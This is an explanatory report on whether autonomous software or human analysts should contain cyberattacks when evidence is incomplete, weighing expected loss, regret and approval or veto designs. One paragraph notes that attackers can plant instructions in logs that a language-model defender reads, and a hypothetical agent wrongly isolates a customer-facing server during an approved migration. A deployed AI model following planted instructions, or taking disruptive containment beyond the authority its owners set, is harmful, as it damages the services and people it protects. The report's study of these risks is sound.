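# Comparing the safety of machine and human responses during an active cyberattack when information is incomplete

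## Active cyberattacks, possible responses and who can make them

A cyberattack on an organisation usually unfolds over hours or days. Intruders get into one computer, learn the layout of the network, collect passwords, spread to more valuable machines, and then steal data, encrypt it for ransom, or do both. The attack is active while the intruders can still do further damage and defenders can still interrupt it. The security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. It works from alerts, which are notices from monitoring tools that some activity may be an attack. The team usually responds to a serious alert with containment, an action that limits an attack in progress, such as isolating a computer or disabling an account.

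An alert is only a suspicion, though. If defenders contain activity that turns out to be legitimate, which is called wrongful containment, they lock out the organisation's own staff or stop its own service. If the activity is an attack and they don't contain it, the intruders carry on. Software can decide within seconds whether to contain the activity. A person takes longer and may learn something decisive in the meantime, but may also be wrong. This report compares an autonomous responder with the human alternative. An autonomous responder is software that selects and carries out a response without a person approving that action, and the human alternative is what a person would have done in the same incident with the information and time available to them.

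### The course of an attack

The DFIR Report's *From Bing Search to Ransomware* reconstructs an intrusion from July 2025. It began when a user searched the web for ManageEngine OpManager, a network monitoring program, and downloaded a doctored installer from a lookalike site. An IT administrator then ran the installer on a server. It installed OpManager but also placed a malicious library beside a genuine Windows program, so that the malware ran inside a process that many security tools trust. From there, the malware connected to servers the attackers controlled.

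About five hours later the attackers added a second remote-control tool, hidden inside a renamed copy of the Windows address book, and mapped the network with ordinary system commands. They created two accounts whose names suggested backup duties and gave one the highest administrative rights in the organisation. On the second day they logged on to a domain controller, the server that holds a Windows network's accounts and passwords, and copied its password database with Microsoft's backup utility. They sent over 75 GB of data to a server in Ukraine. About 44 hours after the first infection they launched Akira, a strain of ransomware (software that encrypts files so its operators can demand payment for the key), and deleted the copies that Windows keeps for recovery. Two days after that they returned and encrypted another part of the network.

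Much of this activity left traces. A detection rule fired because the Windows program was running from the wrong folder. Logs recorded one process accessing another's memory and the intruders deleting their own files. But administrators also create accounts, run backups and log on to servers remotely, and a single log entry rarely shows whether an administrator or an intruder typed the command. The code inside the address-book process existed only in memory, and analysis of the file on disk did not find it.

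Other investigators describe wider gaps. In the 661 cases behind Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), about two-thirds began with a compromised identity, such as a stolen or guessed password, so the intruder's first act looked like a login. Unprotected systems were involved in 29% of the cases. Missing logs were even more common, partly because some firewalls kept logs for only seven days by default, and some for only 24 hours. Routers and remote-access gateways often cannot run monitoring software. Intruders have stayed on such devices for nearly 400 days, far longer than the standard 90 days for which logs are kept, according to Kutscher (2026) in *M-Trends 2026*, the yearly report of the incident-response firm Mandiant. In Airbus Protect's *The 120-Hour Threat* (2026), the attackers used a remote-access program already on the victim's network, and poor logging obscured how they had got in.

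Some of the missing information exists in records that nobody has checked. In *Reconstructing an Akira Ransomware Kill Chain from Perimeter and Endpoint Logs*, Santander Pelaez (2026) traced an intrusion by combining firewall records and Windows event logs, which defenders almost never do. Waiting ten more minutes before responding can help if the missing record is in another system, but not if the firewall has already overwritten it.

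### How fast attackers move

Security firms often measure breakout time, the interval between an intruder's first access and the first move to another machine. For criminal intrusions in 2025, CrowdStrike (2026) put the average at 29 minutes and the fastest case at 27 seconds; in one intrusion, the attacker began taking data within four minutes of entry. ReliaQuest's *2026 annual cyber threat report* (2026) gives an average of 34 minutes for the same year. In the fastest cases in Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), attackers went from first access to data theft in 72 minutes. CrowdStrike (2026) later reported that, in the first half of 2026, one group went from account takeover to data theft in under five minutes.

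Other intervals are much longer. Sophos found a median of 3.4 hours before intruders went after the directory servers that control a Windows network, and a median of three days between an attack's start and its detection. Kutscher gives 14 days for the interval before detection, and 122 days for espionage and for North Korean workers hired under false identities. He also gives a median of 22 seconds between one criminal group gaining access and a second group receiving it, but Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* adds that such hand-offs appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations. A hand-off also doesn't mean that anything has been stolen yet. The training organisation SANS points out that each firm counts its own customers' cases, and most of these firms sell faster response.

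Defenders need to know how much time they have between the first alert and serious damage, and none of these figures measures exactly that. A response helps only if the time to contain, counted from the first alert to effective containment, is shorter. Sophos comes closest to measuring the time available. In its cases, data theft came about 79 hours after the start of the attack but nearly two hours before detection, so responding to the alert seconds faster would not have prevented it. Earlier detection might have, and so might a quick response to some smaller warning days before.

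Encryption leaves responders more to save, because it often spreads machine by machine. On 31 May 2024, analysts at the security company ThreatDown received an alert that thousands of files on a customer's network now ended in ".akira". The first machine was encrypted at 9:37 a.m., a second at 9:48 and a third at 10:25. A responder who had cut off the right machine by 9:45 might have spared the other two, but it was unclear which machine that was. The alert pointed to a core Windows process, and network traffic suggested that the domain controller, which was the second machine encrypted, was distributing the ransomware, but the analysts lacked firm proof.

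### Renamed files on a critical server

Mass file renaming also has innocent causes. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026), a proposal for governing automated cyber defence, gives a hypothetical example. A defensive agent observes mass renaming on a critical application server and takes it for ransomware. It isolates the server from the network, ends the open sessions and freezes the identity under which the server's software runs. The renaming was in fact part of an approved bulk data migration, and the isolation disrupts a service that customers use. The example is useful because the evidence at the time of the alert fits both ransomware and a migration. The paper does not measure how often such cases occur.

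Several kinds of evidence could help distinguish a migration from ransomware. A change record would show that someone had approved a migration of these files for this hour. Deleted recovery copies would point to ransomware, as would a file extension that matches a known strain or the same pattern starting on a second machine. The server's owner might also be reachable by phone to confirm whether the migration was planned. In the scenario, the migration window was in the organisation's planning records but not in the agent's instructions, so the agent had to act without that information. Even the change record would not prove the server safe, since an intruder can attack during a real migration.

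### Responses from mildest to most drastic

Whoever decides about the server has more choices than isolating it or leaving it alone.

| Response | What it disrupts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Observe: collect more evidence and leave everything running | Nothing, but an attack continues | Nothing to undo |
| Throttle: slow file changes, logins or network traffic | Legitimate work slows down | Lift the limit |
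| Isolate one computer from the network | Every service that depends on that computer | Reconnect it, often within minutes; restart interrupted jobs |
| Disable an account | The person, or any program, that uses it | Re-enable it; check what failed in the meantime |
| Revoke credentials across an organisation | Nearly all staff and automated services at once | Issue new credentials and sign everyone in again |
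| Shut down a network | Everything on it, possibly including the defenders' own tools | Restart systems in order and test them, over hours or days |

This order is approximate because isolating a laptop inconveniences one employee, but isolating a payment server may cause more disruption than disabling fifty accounts. Kang and colleagues treat quarantining a single machine as reversible within minutes and classify revoking credentials across an organisation as high-impact. They also list narrower alternatives to revocation, such as blocking one source of traffic or asking users to prove their identity again.

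A command can have lasting effects even if it is later reversed. In the migration scenario, the rollback works as planned, but customers have still lost the service for a while. Stopping a copying job halfway may leave files in two places and require hours of checking. Switching off a machine can also destroy evidence. In the July 2025 intrusion, analysts found injected code in memory that would have been lost in a shutdown.

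### Kinds of machine responder

The simplest machine responder follows fixed rules. A person writes a condition and an action in advance, for example "if more than 500 files change name within a minute, isolate the machine", and the software applies them. It is fast, and its owners can read exactly what it will do. But it will respond to a file migration that renames many files as if it were ransomware, unless someone has written an exception.

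An agent trained by reinforcement learning learns by trial and error, usually in a simulated network. It tries a response, receives a numerical reward or penalty, and over many rounds settles on a policy, which maps observations to actions. It can learn that one more observation is sometimes worth the delay. The policy depends on how the designers built the simulator and set the reward. For example, if no simulated server ever ran a migration, the agent will not have learned in training to expect one.

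Agents built on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to interpret and produce language, can use evidence that nobody has turned into numbers. One could read the renaming alert, search the logs, find the migration ticket and decide whether to call the tool that isolates the server, but it could also misread the ticket. Because it reads text from the network it defends, an attacker may plant instructions there for it to follow. CrowdStrike counted more than 90 organisations where attackers had injected malicious prompts into legitimate AI tools in 2025. It does not describe those tools as automated defenders, but a defender that reads untrusted text is vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

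One system can combine several methods. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, describes a design from a NATO research project in which the software diagnoses the situation, draws up alternative plans and assesses their risks before it acts. When time is short, it uses simple condition-action rules instead. Automated responses therefore also involve a trade-off between speed and deliberation, though on a shorter timescale than human responses.

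### Who has the last word

The same software can be given very different levels of authority. If it only *advises*, it explains the renaming alert and suggests isolation, and a person decides what to do and does it. If it needs *approval*, it prepares the whole action but doesn't carry it out until someone agrees. If people have a *veto*, it goes ahead unless someone stops it within a set time. If it *acts alone*, people find out afterwards. An organisation can mix these, for instance by letting software throttle a server on its own but requiring a person to approve isolation. The organisation has to set these limits before an attack.

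Kang and colleagues put advice and approval into one category, in which the agent proposes and a human ratifies. The two are worth separating because an agent that only advises leaves the analyst to work out a response, whereas one that requests approval presents a finished response. This saves time but may also discourage the analyst from checking the response.

Requiring approval and allowing a veto differ most when nobody answers, because the machine then leaves the server connected in the first case and disconnects it in the second. This is a realistic possibility, since Sophos found that attackers launched 88% of ransomware outside the victim's business hours. Staff may also have too little time to use a veto. Kang and colleagues therefore propose measuring the probability that a qualified person could override the machine within the time allowed, using records of how quickly staff have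 acknowledged past requests. If an analyst needs six minutes to understand the alert and the machine waits for two, the machine will act before the analyst can decide whether to stop it.

Kott doubts that human intervention during an attack would help. He compares it to a passenger grabbing the wheel of a self-driving car as a pedestrian steps out, and thinks a person has even less chance in a computer network, where events are too many and too brief. He offers no measurements of people and agents facing the same attack to support the analogy. He thinks people should instead shape the agent beforehand and adjust its goals and limits as they watch it work. His argument is strongest for the cases he has in mind, vehicles and industrial robots that attackers may have cut off from their operators. It applies less well to a company whose intruders have been inside for three days and whose migration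 manager is at her desk.

### What makes a response safe

Kott also states the balance that any comparison has to respect: the risk that the agent's action harms a friendly computer, against the losses if it does not act. A safe response, accordingly, is one that keeps the sum of two harms low:

*total harm = damage from the attack that still occurs + damage from the response itself*

Both terms apply to people and machines, whether the responder acts or does nothing. If the renaming is ransomware and the responder waits, nearly all the harm is in the first term, as files are encrypted, perhaps on several machines. Isolation reduces that harm but doesn't eliminate it if the ransomware is coming from the domain controller. If the renaming is a migration, the first term is zero, and isolation causes only the second kind of harm by breaking a service and leaving the copy half finished.

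The safety of a response depends on how much harm it does, as well as on whether it was correct. Isolation takes the customers' service down whether or not there is an attack, so even a correct containment does damage, and a milder response that stops the same attack is safer. Mistakes also differ in severity. Ten minutes without a booking system is a smaller loss than an encrypted customer database, but ten minutes may be too long for a hospital's medication system. Nobody can know at the moment of the alert whether the files are being attacked or just moved, so the choice has to be based on expected loss, which weights each possible harm by its probability.

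## Choosing between acting now and investigating first

To compare responses by expected loss, a defender needs a belief about the state of the network and a loss for each outcome. A belief is the probability the defender assigns to each possible state, given the evidence so far. The server with the renamed files is either under attack or undergoing an approved migration, so a belief of 0.3 in an attack leaves 0.7 for the migration. A loss measures how bad an outcome is, in a unit such as money that can cover both an hour's outage and a folder of encrypted files. The expected loss of a response is the average of its losses in the two states, weighted by their probabilities.

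Kott's balance between the harm of acting and the harm of not acting then becomes an inequality. Isolating the server is better than leaving it alone if

*belief in an attack × damage that isolation would prevent > belief in a migration × damage that isolation would do*

Kott puts no numbers on either side of the inequality. He accepts that the risk on the right side can't be eliminated, since nothing can guarantee that a defensive agent won't corrupt data or disable software on the computer it protects. The inequality leaves out the option of waiting to find out more, which gives an attacker time but may prevent a mistake.

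### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Isolating the server during a migration causes 100 units of harm. An attack causes *r* units of harm per minute until it is contained. After the renaming alert, the estimated probability of an attack is 0.3. The machine always isolates the server at minute 1. The person investigates first and decides at minute 30. She recognises every attack, but she also mistakes 5% of migrations for attacks and isolates the server. The example omits the harm from isolating a server that is under attack, because it would be the same for the machine and the person and wouldn't affect the difference between them.

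The expected losses are:

*machine: 0.3 × r + 0.7 × 100 = 0.3r + 70*

*person: 0.3 × 30r + 0.7 × 0.05 × 100 = 9r + 3.5*

If an attack does 5 units of damage a minute, the machine's expected loss is 71.5 and the person's is 48.5, so it is better to let her investigate. At 10 units a minute, the machine's expected loss is 73 and the person's is 93.5, so it is better to let the machine act. The two losses are equal at about 7.6 units a minute. Most of the machine's loss comes from migrations that it interrupts, and most of the person's comes from attacks that run for half an hour, so an increase in damage per minute adds far more to her loss than to the machine's.

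The choice also depends on the estimated probability of an attack. If the files are part of a migration, immediate isolation results in a loss of 100 units, 95 more than the average loss of 5 when the decision is left to the person. If the files are under attack, immediate isolation prevents 29 minutes of damage, or 145 units when r is 5. Immediate isolation therefore has the lower expected loss when the estimated probability of an attack exceeds 95 ÷ (95 + 145), or about 0.40. When r is 10, the threshold falls to about 0.25.

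The machine in the example is crude, since it isolates the server at every alert and is wrong 70% of the time. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports a simulation in which software that acted only on high-confidence verdicts carried out 16 containments a day, 2 of them wrongful, but also dismissed some real attacks. If an alert were as reliable as the ones this software acted on, immediate isolation would be the better choice at either speed of attack.

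### What more information is worth

The value of information is the improvement a decision-maker can expect from learning something before choosing. Analysts usually measure it as an expected gain in money (*On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*). If the person in the example could finish her investigation by minute 1, the expected loss would be 0.3r + 3.5, compared with 0.3r + 70 for isolating the server without investigating, so the information would reduce the expected loss by 66.5 units. But she needs 29 more minutes to get it, and with a 30% chance of an attack, that delay adds 8.7r to the expected loss. The added loss is 43.5 units when r is 5, which is less than the 66.5-unit reduction, but 87 units when r is 10, which is more.

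The same calculation gives a time limit for the investigation. At 5 units a minute, the person does better than the machine if she decides within about 45 minutes, and at 10 units a minute she has about 23 minutes. A team could therefore improve its result by speeding up its analysts as well as by handing the decision to software.

Horvitz and Barry (2013), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, worked on a similar problem at NASA's Mission Control Center, where engineers monitored the Space Shuttle's engines. The data were already in the computer, but an engineer needed time to read them while a fault grew worse. Horvitz and Barry subtract the harm caused by that delay from the value of the information. They also point out that information has no value if it doesn't change the action. For example, if defenders would isolate the server whatever its owner said, they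 should not spend ten minutes trying to phone her first.

Kott's objection to human intervention amounts to a claim that the harm from delay outweighs the value of anything a person could learn. That is plausible when a response has to come within seconds, but defenders of a file server may have 23 or 45 minutes.

A defender who decides to investigate still has to choose what to look at first. Liu and Wang (2026), in *HESP*, describe a controller that makes this choice for a small language model investigating alerts. It keeps a list of possible explanations with a probability for each, and ranks the available queries by

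*(uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the query) ÷ cost of the query*

In one case the alert was a spike in failed logins and web errors, with nine possible explanations, each given a probability of 0.11. The controller checked where the traffic came from, which left four plausible explanations, and then the pattern of requests, which left three. It then checked the configuration of an administration page and found that the page was open to the internet without a password, which raised the probability of that explanation to 0.97. The three queries took about five seconds. The language model had proposed reading the login records each time, which would have provided much less information.

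However, reducing uncertainty and reducing loss are different aims. A query that distinguishes two strains of ransomware removes much uncertainty, but it has no value at that moment if the response to both is isolation. The controller also stops investigating once an explanation reaches a probability of 0.8, whatever the stakes. That may suit Liu and Wang's system, which passes its conclusion to a human analyst and never carries out a response. In the file-renaming example, a responder that waited for 0.8 would leave the server connected long after the probability had passed 0.40, the level at which isolation becomes the better choice.

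*Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge, 2013) describes Protos, an experimental program that advised on emergency medical treatment and let the stakes determine when to stop calculating. Before each further round of calculation, Protos estimated whether a more accurate probability would be worth the delay. For a suspected breathing disorder, it calculated for 20 seconds and then recommended against a dangerous treatment. When the researchers reduced the penalty for delay, it calculated for 40 seconds.

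In their model, the threshold for acting can also rise during the delay. Treatment helps a sick patient less the later it starts, but it still harms a healthy one, so a doctor needs to be more confident that the patient is sick to justify treating them. Similarly, isolating a server after ransomware has encrypted most of its files saves little, unless the ransomware could still spread from there. A defender who has waited an hour may therefore need better evidence to justify isolating the server than one who has waited a minute.

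### Preparing for the worst case

Minimising expected loss is only one rule for choosing. *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) traces the main alternatives to two statisticians. Abraham Wald considered a decision-maker who has no probabilities and picks the action whose largest possible loss is smallest. In a 1951 review of Wald's book, Leonard Savage suggested picking the action whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the difference between an action's loss in a given state and the smallest loss any available action would have had in that state.

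If an attack causes a loss of 5 units a minute, the machine's worst case is an interrupted migration, with a loss of 100. The person's worst case is an attack that runs for 30 minutes, with a loss of 150. Wald's rule therefore selects the machine, although the person has the lower expected loss. Savage's rule also selects the machine, because the machine's largest regret is 95 and the person's is 145.

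Wald's and Savage's rules can also disagree with each other. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains that worst-case loss counts all the damage in a state, whereas regret counts only the part that a better choice would have avoided. Suppose the attack does only 2 units of damage a minute, but the intruders stole data worth 120 units before the alert. The worst-case loss is now 122 for the machine and 180 for the person, so Wald's rule still selects the machine. The largest regrets are 95 for the machine and 58 for the person, so Savage's rule selects the person. Regret gives the more sensible answer here because nobody can save the stolen data. This situation is common, since data theft typically came before detection in the cases Sophos studied.

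Neither rule depends on how likely an attack is. If only one alert in a hundred were a real attack at 5 units a minute, the worst-case rule would still require isolating the server every time. Across a hundred such alerts, losses would total 9,905 units with the machine and 645 with the person, so a company that receives many similar alerts has good reason to prefer expected loss. The argument for the other rules is stronger when nobody can give a credible probability. If the evidence supports any probability of attack between 0.1 and 0.6, minimizing expected loss means choosing the person at 0.1 and the machine at 0.6.

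### Throttling first

The example has so far considered only whether to isolate now or later. The machine could also slow file changes at minute 1 and leave the decision about isolation to the person at minute 30. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that this throttling cuts an attack's harm per minute to a fifth and that slowing a migration for half an hour does 10 units of harm. An attack then does r units of harm in the first minute and 0.2r in each of the next 29, or 6.8r in total. For a migration, the throttling does 10 units of harm and the person's occasional mistake adds an average of 5.

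| Response | Loss in an attack, r = 5 | Average loss in a migration | Expected loss, r = 5 | Expected loss, r = 10 | Largest regret, r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine isolates at minute 1 | 5 | 100 | 71.5 | 73 | 95 |
| Person decides at minute 30 | 150 | 5 | 48.5 | 93.5 | 145 |
| Machine throttles at minute 1, person decides at minute 30 | 34 | 15 | 20.7 | 30.9 | 29 |

Throttling has the lowest expected loss at both speeds and the smallest regret. It works well because the machine acts quickly and leaves the judgement to a person, and a mistake by the machine causes a loss of only 10. Its worst-case loss of 34 is also the lowest of the three if the person's errors are averaged. However, its single unluckiest outcome, throttling followed by wrongful isolation, is a loss of 110, slightly more than the machine's 100.

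These results depend on how well throttling works. At 5 units a minute, throttling beats the person acting alone if it stops at least about a sixth of the damage. If it stops none, because the intruders are stealing files rather than changing them, it adds 7 units to the expected loss.

Some designers use reversibility to decide what a machine may do by itself. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) permits reversible containment after internal checks and leaves irreversible network changes to a person. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) adds other conditions that favour autonomy, including a decision window too short for competent review and an adversary who benefits from delay. The example supports relying on reversibility as long as "reversible" means that a mistake does little harm, because isolation at minute 1 is also reversible but still causes a loss of 100.

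A machine can also ask a person to approve isolation. Suppose she receives a finished proposal and answers at minute 6. She approves it in every attack and, because she has less time to check, in 20% of migrations. The expected loss is 23 when r is 5 and 32 when r is 10, close to the results for throttling. But if she approves almost anything the machine proposes, including 80% of migrations, the losses rise to 65 and 74. Approval is then worse than her own slow investigation when r is 5, and slightly worse than letting the machine act alone when r is 10. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* warns that a high volume of requests can lead reviewers to approve almost anything.

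### Deciding again as evidence arrives

In a real incident, the defender makes many decisions as new log entries arrive and the attack advances. Researchers often model this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the decision-maker must infer the hidden state from imperfect signals. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action.

For the renamed files, the hidden state is whether the server is under attack. Suppose the machine looks for a signal at minute 2 by searching the company's planning records. It finds an approved migration in 80% of real migrations, because staff sometimes forget to file one, and in 5% of attacks, which happen to coincide with a planned migration. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives the new belief in an attack:

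*new belief = (0.3 × chance of the signal in an attack) ÷ (0.3 × chance of the signal in an attack + 0.7 × chance of the signal in a migration)*

The belief drops from 0.3 to about 0.03 if the machine finds a record and rises to about 0.67 if it finds none. A policy assigns an action to every belief, and a sensible one here is to isolate the server at once at 0.67 and leave the case to the person at 0.03. With r at 5, the expected loss of this policy is 21.9, less than half that of the person investigating every alert. The one-minute search also saves her about two in five investigations.

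If the machine can't reach the planning system, it has no new evidence about whether a record exists, so the belief should stay at 0.3. Kang and colleagues propose reducing an agent's authority when information about planned changes is missing, and requiring two independent signs of ransomware before containment. The signs have to be independent because two tools that both react to renamed files count the same evidence twice.

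The belief in a POMDP also changes because time passes. In *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping*, Hammar and Stadler (2021) model a company whose defender counts alerts and login attempts. Every 30 seconds the defender either keeps watching or blocks the network's gateway, which shuts out both intruders and customers. If no intrusion has begun, one begins with probability 0.2 at each step. A defender who assigns a probability of 0.3 to an intrusion being under way should raise it to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44 one step later, before looking at any new alerts. The defender then uses Bayes' rule to raise or lower that probability based on the new alerts.

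Hammar and Stadler prove that one of the best possible policies in their model is to block the gateway as soon as the defender's belief in an intrusion reaches a threshold. The proof compares the expected reward for blocking now with the expected reward for watching a little longer and then choosing well. In their simulation, a defender that blocked at the first alert acted too early in 80% of episodes. The policies they trained by reinforcement learning did much better, and usually waited until the total number of alerts had passed about 130.

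Blocking the gateway ends each episode, so this model does not allow a mild first response. *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (2021) allows several defensive actions in succession. In such a model, the threshold can differ between actions. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) defines a separate threshold for each number of actions left.

### Two ways to define the cost

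The choice of costs affects a POMDP's recommendations as much as the mathematics does. Booker and Musman (2020), in *A Model-Based, Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Automated Cyber Response*, get the costs from the system's owners. They illustrate their method with a network of four computers: two valuable targets and two that sit between the targets and the attacker. Each computer is either compromised or not, which gives 16 possible hidden states. A sensor on each computer reports "good" or "bad", sometimes wrongly.

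The defender gains 10 points for every step in which both targets are safe and loses 800 if the attacker reaches either. It loses 30 points for resetting one of the middle computers and 50 for resetting everything. There is no penalty for doing nothing. Losing a target is therefore as bad as 16 complete resets, so a defender with unreliable sensors may do well to reset everything occasionally as a precaution.

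Even this small network can need a complicated policy. In one version, the sensors raise false alarms 10% of the time and the attacker stays idle in 90% of steps. The best policy for that version includes a long chain of decisions in case repeated false alarms are hiding a real compromise. For some other versions, a diagram of the best policy has more than 100,000 points. Booker and Musman conclude that a hurried person probably couldn't make such decisions well, but they didn't test this on people. They also expect short, simple strategies to work well in practice, which weakens the argument that human defenders would fall far behind.

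Real networks are too large for anyone to calculate the best policy in advance. Booker and Musman's planner instead chooses one action at a time. It uses a simulator to look ahead from the current belief, considering every available action but only a random sample of the signals that might follow. The owners supply the preferences that determine the losses, and can also supply initial beliefs and standard procedures that constrain the planner.

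In a larger example, an attacker steals a password and uses it to reach a file server, where it alters files that a business process needs. The sensors miss the theft but detect the move to the server. If the planner can only restore the server, it does so, and the attacker can come back. Once the researchers add an option to disable accounts, the planner disables the stolen one and the attack ends, as long as losing the account wouldn't do too much harm. A comparison between a machine and a person can therefore depend on which actions each is allowed to take, since a person who can disable accounts might easily outperform a better planner that can't. Booker and Musman also suggest using automated responses to buy time while analysts assess the situation, much as throttling does in the worked example.

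In *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, Gao, Hammar and Li (2026) define cost as the time needed to recover. The hidden state is which of six goals the defender has met: containing the attack, assessing its extent, preserving the evidence, evicting the attacker, hardening the system and restoring its services. The signals are the text of logs and alerts. Actions take different amounts of time, perhaps a few seconds to isolate a computer and half an hour to run a full scan. The best policy meets all six goals in the least total time.

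The responder is a language model that performs each part of the POMDP in turn. It reads the logs and estimates which goals are complete. It then proposes three possible actions, simulates three ways that events could unfold after each, and chooses the action with the shortest average recovery time. It also predicts the next alerts. If the real alerts look quite different, a larger model revises the guess about what the attacker is doing, and planning resumes from the revised guess.

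Recovery time is a reasonable measure once an organisation knows it is under attack, but it can't be used to decide whether to isolate the server with the renamed files. The checklist covers only attacks and has no state for an innocent migration. Isolation takes only seconds, so it adds little to recovery time even if it cuts off every customer. The language model is instructed to avoid unnecessary disruption, but the quantity it minimises includes no penalty for disruption. Booker and Musman's method can include that penalty if someone can specify it.

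### When the assumptions fail

The calculations so far assume the costs are known. Booker and Musman say they chose their point values "somewhat arbitrarily", and the values in other models differ widely. In Hammar and Stadler's model, the reward for stopping an intrusion equals that for 10 steps of normal service, while in *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* it equals that for 50. In the file-renaming example, doubling the cost of wrongful isolation to 200 moves the break-even point between the machine and the person from 7.6 units a minute to 15.3. Few organisations could tell whether a particular attack is above or below that point.

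Defenders can at least estimate the harm from each choice before an incident. Horvitz and Rutledge asked an emergency physician what risk of death would be as bad as a given delay in treatment. The owner of a server could say how long an outage she would accept to prevent one minute of encryption. Past incidents are a less complete guide because they never show how much harm the other response would have caused.

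Losses from an attack also may not rise steadily. *Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013) distinguishes losses that grow throughout a delay from losses that stay near zero until a deadline and then jump. Suppose an attacker prepares for 40 minutes and then encrypts everything at once, causing a loss of 400. That averages 10 units a minute, a rate at which the machine did better when losses rose steadily. But the person decides at minute 30, before any damage, so her expected loss is only 3.5 and the machine's is 70. If the attacker needs just 20 minutes, her expected loss rises to 123.5. The ransomware that ThreatDown's analysts faced was somewhere between the two patterns, encrypting computers 11 and then 37 minutes apart.

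The example also assumes that the person never misses an attack, which favors her. If she missed one attack in ten and each missed attack eventually caused a loss of 1,000 units, her expected loss at 5 units a minute would rise from 48.5 to 74, and the machine would become the better choice. A fair comparison needs error rates for both the person and the machine.

Beliefs also have to be accurate. Probabilities are calibrated if they match how often attacks occur, so that about 30% of the alerts given a probability of 0.3 turn out to be attacks. If software reports 0.5 when the true figure is 0.1, it will isolate the server at 5 units a minute, with an expected loss of 90.5, compared with 19.5 for the person. Language models can be a poor source of these probabilities. When Liu and Wang had small models estimate how likely each query result was under each explanation, the system reached a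 verified verdict in only 7% to 38% of cases. When the probabilities were instead counted from earlier test runs, the system reached a verified verdict every time with one of those models. Even good probabilities fail if the true explanation isn't on the list, as when an agent has no information about migrations.

The hardest assumption to defend is that the attacker behaves the same way whatever the defender does. Hammar and Stadler's attacker follows a fixed sequence of steps, which they acknowledge as a limitation, and Liu and Wang do not study manipulated evidence. A real intruder who learns the defender's rule can exploit it. If intruders read the company's planning records and launched 90% of their attacks during approved migrations, the machine that searches those records would pass most attacks to the person, who takes half an hour. At 5 units a minute, the machine's expected loss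 would rise from 21.9 to 57.6, which is worse than if the person had investigated every alert. An intruder could also rename harmless files to make the machine take the server offline by itself.

Attackers also already exploit people's predictable habits by launching ransomware at night. Booker and Musman suggest planning against an attacker who always makes the most damaging move. This protects the defender from an attacker who adapts, but it can also make the defender too cautious against an ordinary intruder who makes mistakes.

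## Why the outcome of the other response is never seen

The machine and the person could be compared in the worked example because the loss from each response was fixed in advance. In a real incident, defenders see only the loss from the response they used. If software isolates the server at minute 1 and the renaming stops, nobody learns how many files an attacker would have encrypted by minute 30, or whether an analyst would have stopped him at minute 10. The result that the other response would have produced is called the counterfactual outcome.

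Defenders usually learn less from containment than from waiting. If they leave the server running, they will often find out whether the files were under attack, but isolating it also cuts off the attacker, whose next steps would have shown what he wanted. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) discusses the same difficulty in bail hearings, where it is known as the selective labels problem. A judge who demands cash bail can't learn whether the defendant would have committed a crime if released without it.

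Security records rarely show what would have happened under the other response. *Gather or Act?* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, 2026) points out that incident logs contain only one action per situation. The paper also reviews public datasets of attacks and faults on industrial systems, and none of them shows what a different defensive action would have caused.

### Uncertainty that remains afterwards

Even the outcome that did occur can be hard to establish. After isolating the server, investigators may find a migration ticket or a known strain of ransomware, but the firewall may also have overwritten its logs. Organisations then tend to treat the analyst's final verdict as the truth. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) calls such substitutes proxy labels, and argues that many assumptions researchers make when using them are unlikely to hold in practice.

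An analyst's verdict is a particularly poor proxy here because every disagreement counts as the machine's mistake. An alert that the analyst closed as harmless may also be part of an intrusion that nobody has discovered yet. A fairer check would use evidence that neither responder produced, such as a later forensic investigation, and would mark some cases as unresolved.

### Judging a decision by its result

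Suppose a responder has good reason to put the probability of an attack at 0.3 and leaves the server running. The decision will look negligent if the activity turns out to be an attack, but wise if it turns out to be a migration. This is outcome bias, the tendency to rate a decision by its result even when the result adds nothing to what the decision-maker could have known.

*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) demonstrates the bias in five experiments. In the first, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One case described a heart operation that relieves pain and adds five years to life expectancy but kills 8% of patients. The students rated the physician's decision to operate 0.85 on average when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died. Seven of the eight students the researchers questioned afterwards said that outcomes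 should not count, but those seven also showed the bias.

The second experiment tested a possible cause of the bias. When a physician had chosen to operate and the operation succeeded, 41 students gave more weight to the arguments for operating. This pattern did not appear when the patient had made the decision, so it explains the bias only in part. The third experiment used gambles because in medicine, as in security, people seldom know what the other choice would have brought. A man took a certain $200 instead of an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice 15.1 when they knew the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when they knew it would have won. So people would not judge decisions fairly even if they knew exactly what the other choice would have brought. In the fourth experiment, participants also expected a physician to be less competent in the future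 if the outcome had been bad.

The fifth experiment is the most relevant to whether to leave a machine in charge. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students whether they would let another student choose gambles for them. Students became more willing after the other student had won and less willing after a loss, even in a version where the losing student had reasoned better. An organisation that withdraws its software's authority after one unlucky containment, or extends it after a lucky one, may be making the same mistake.

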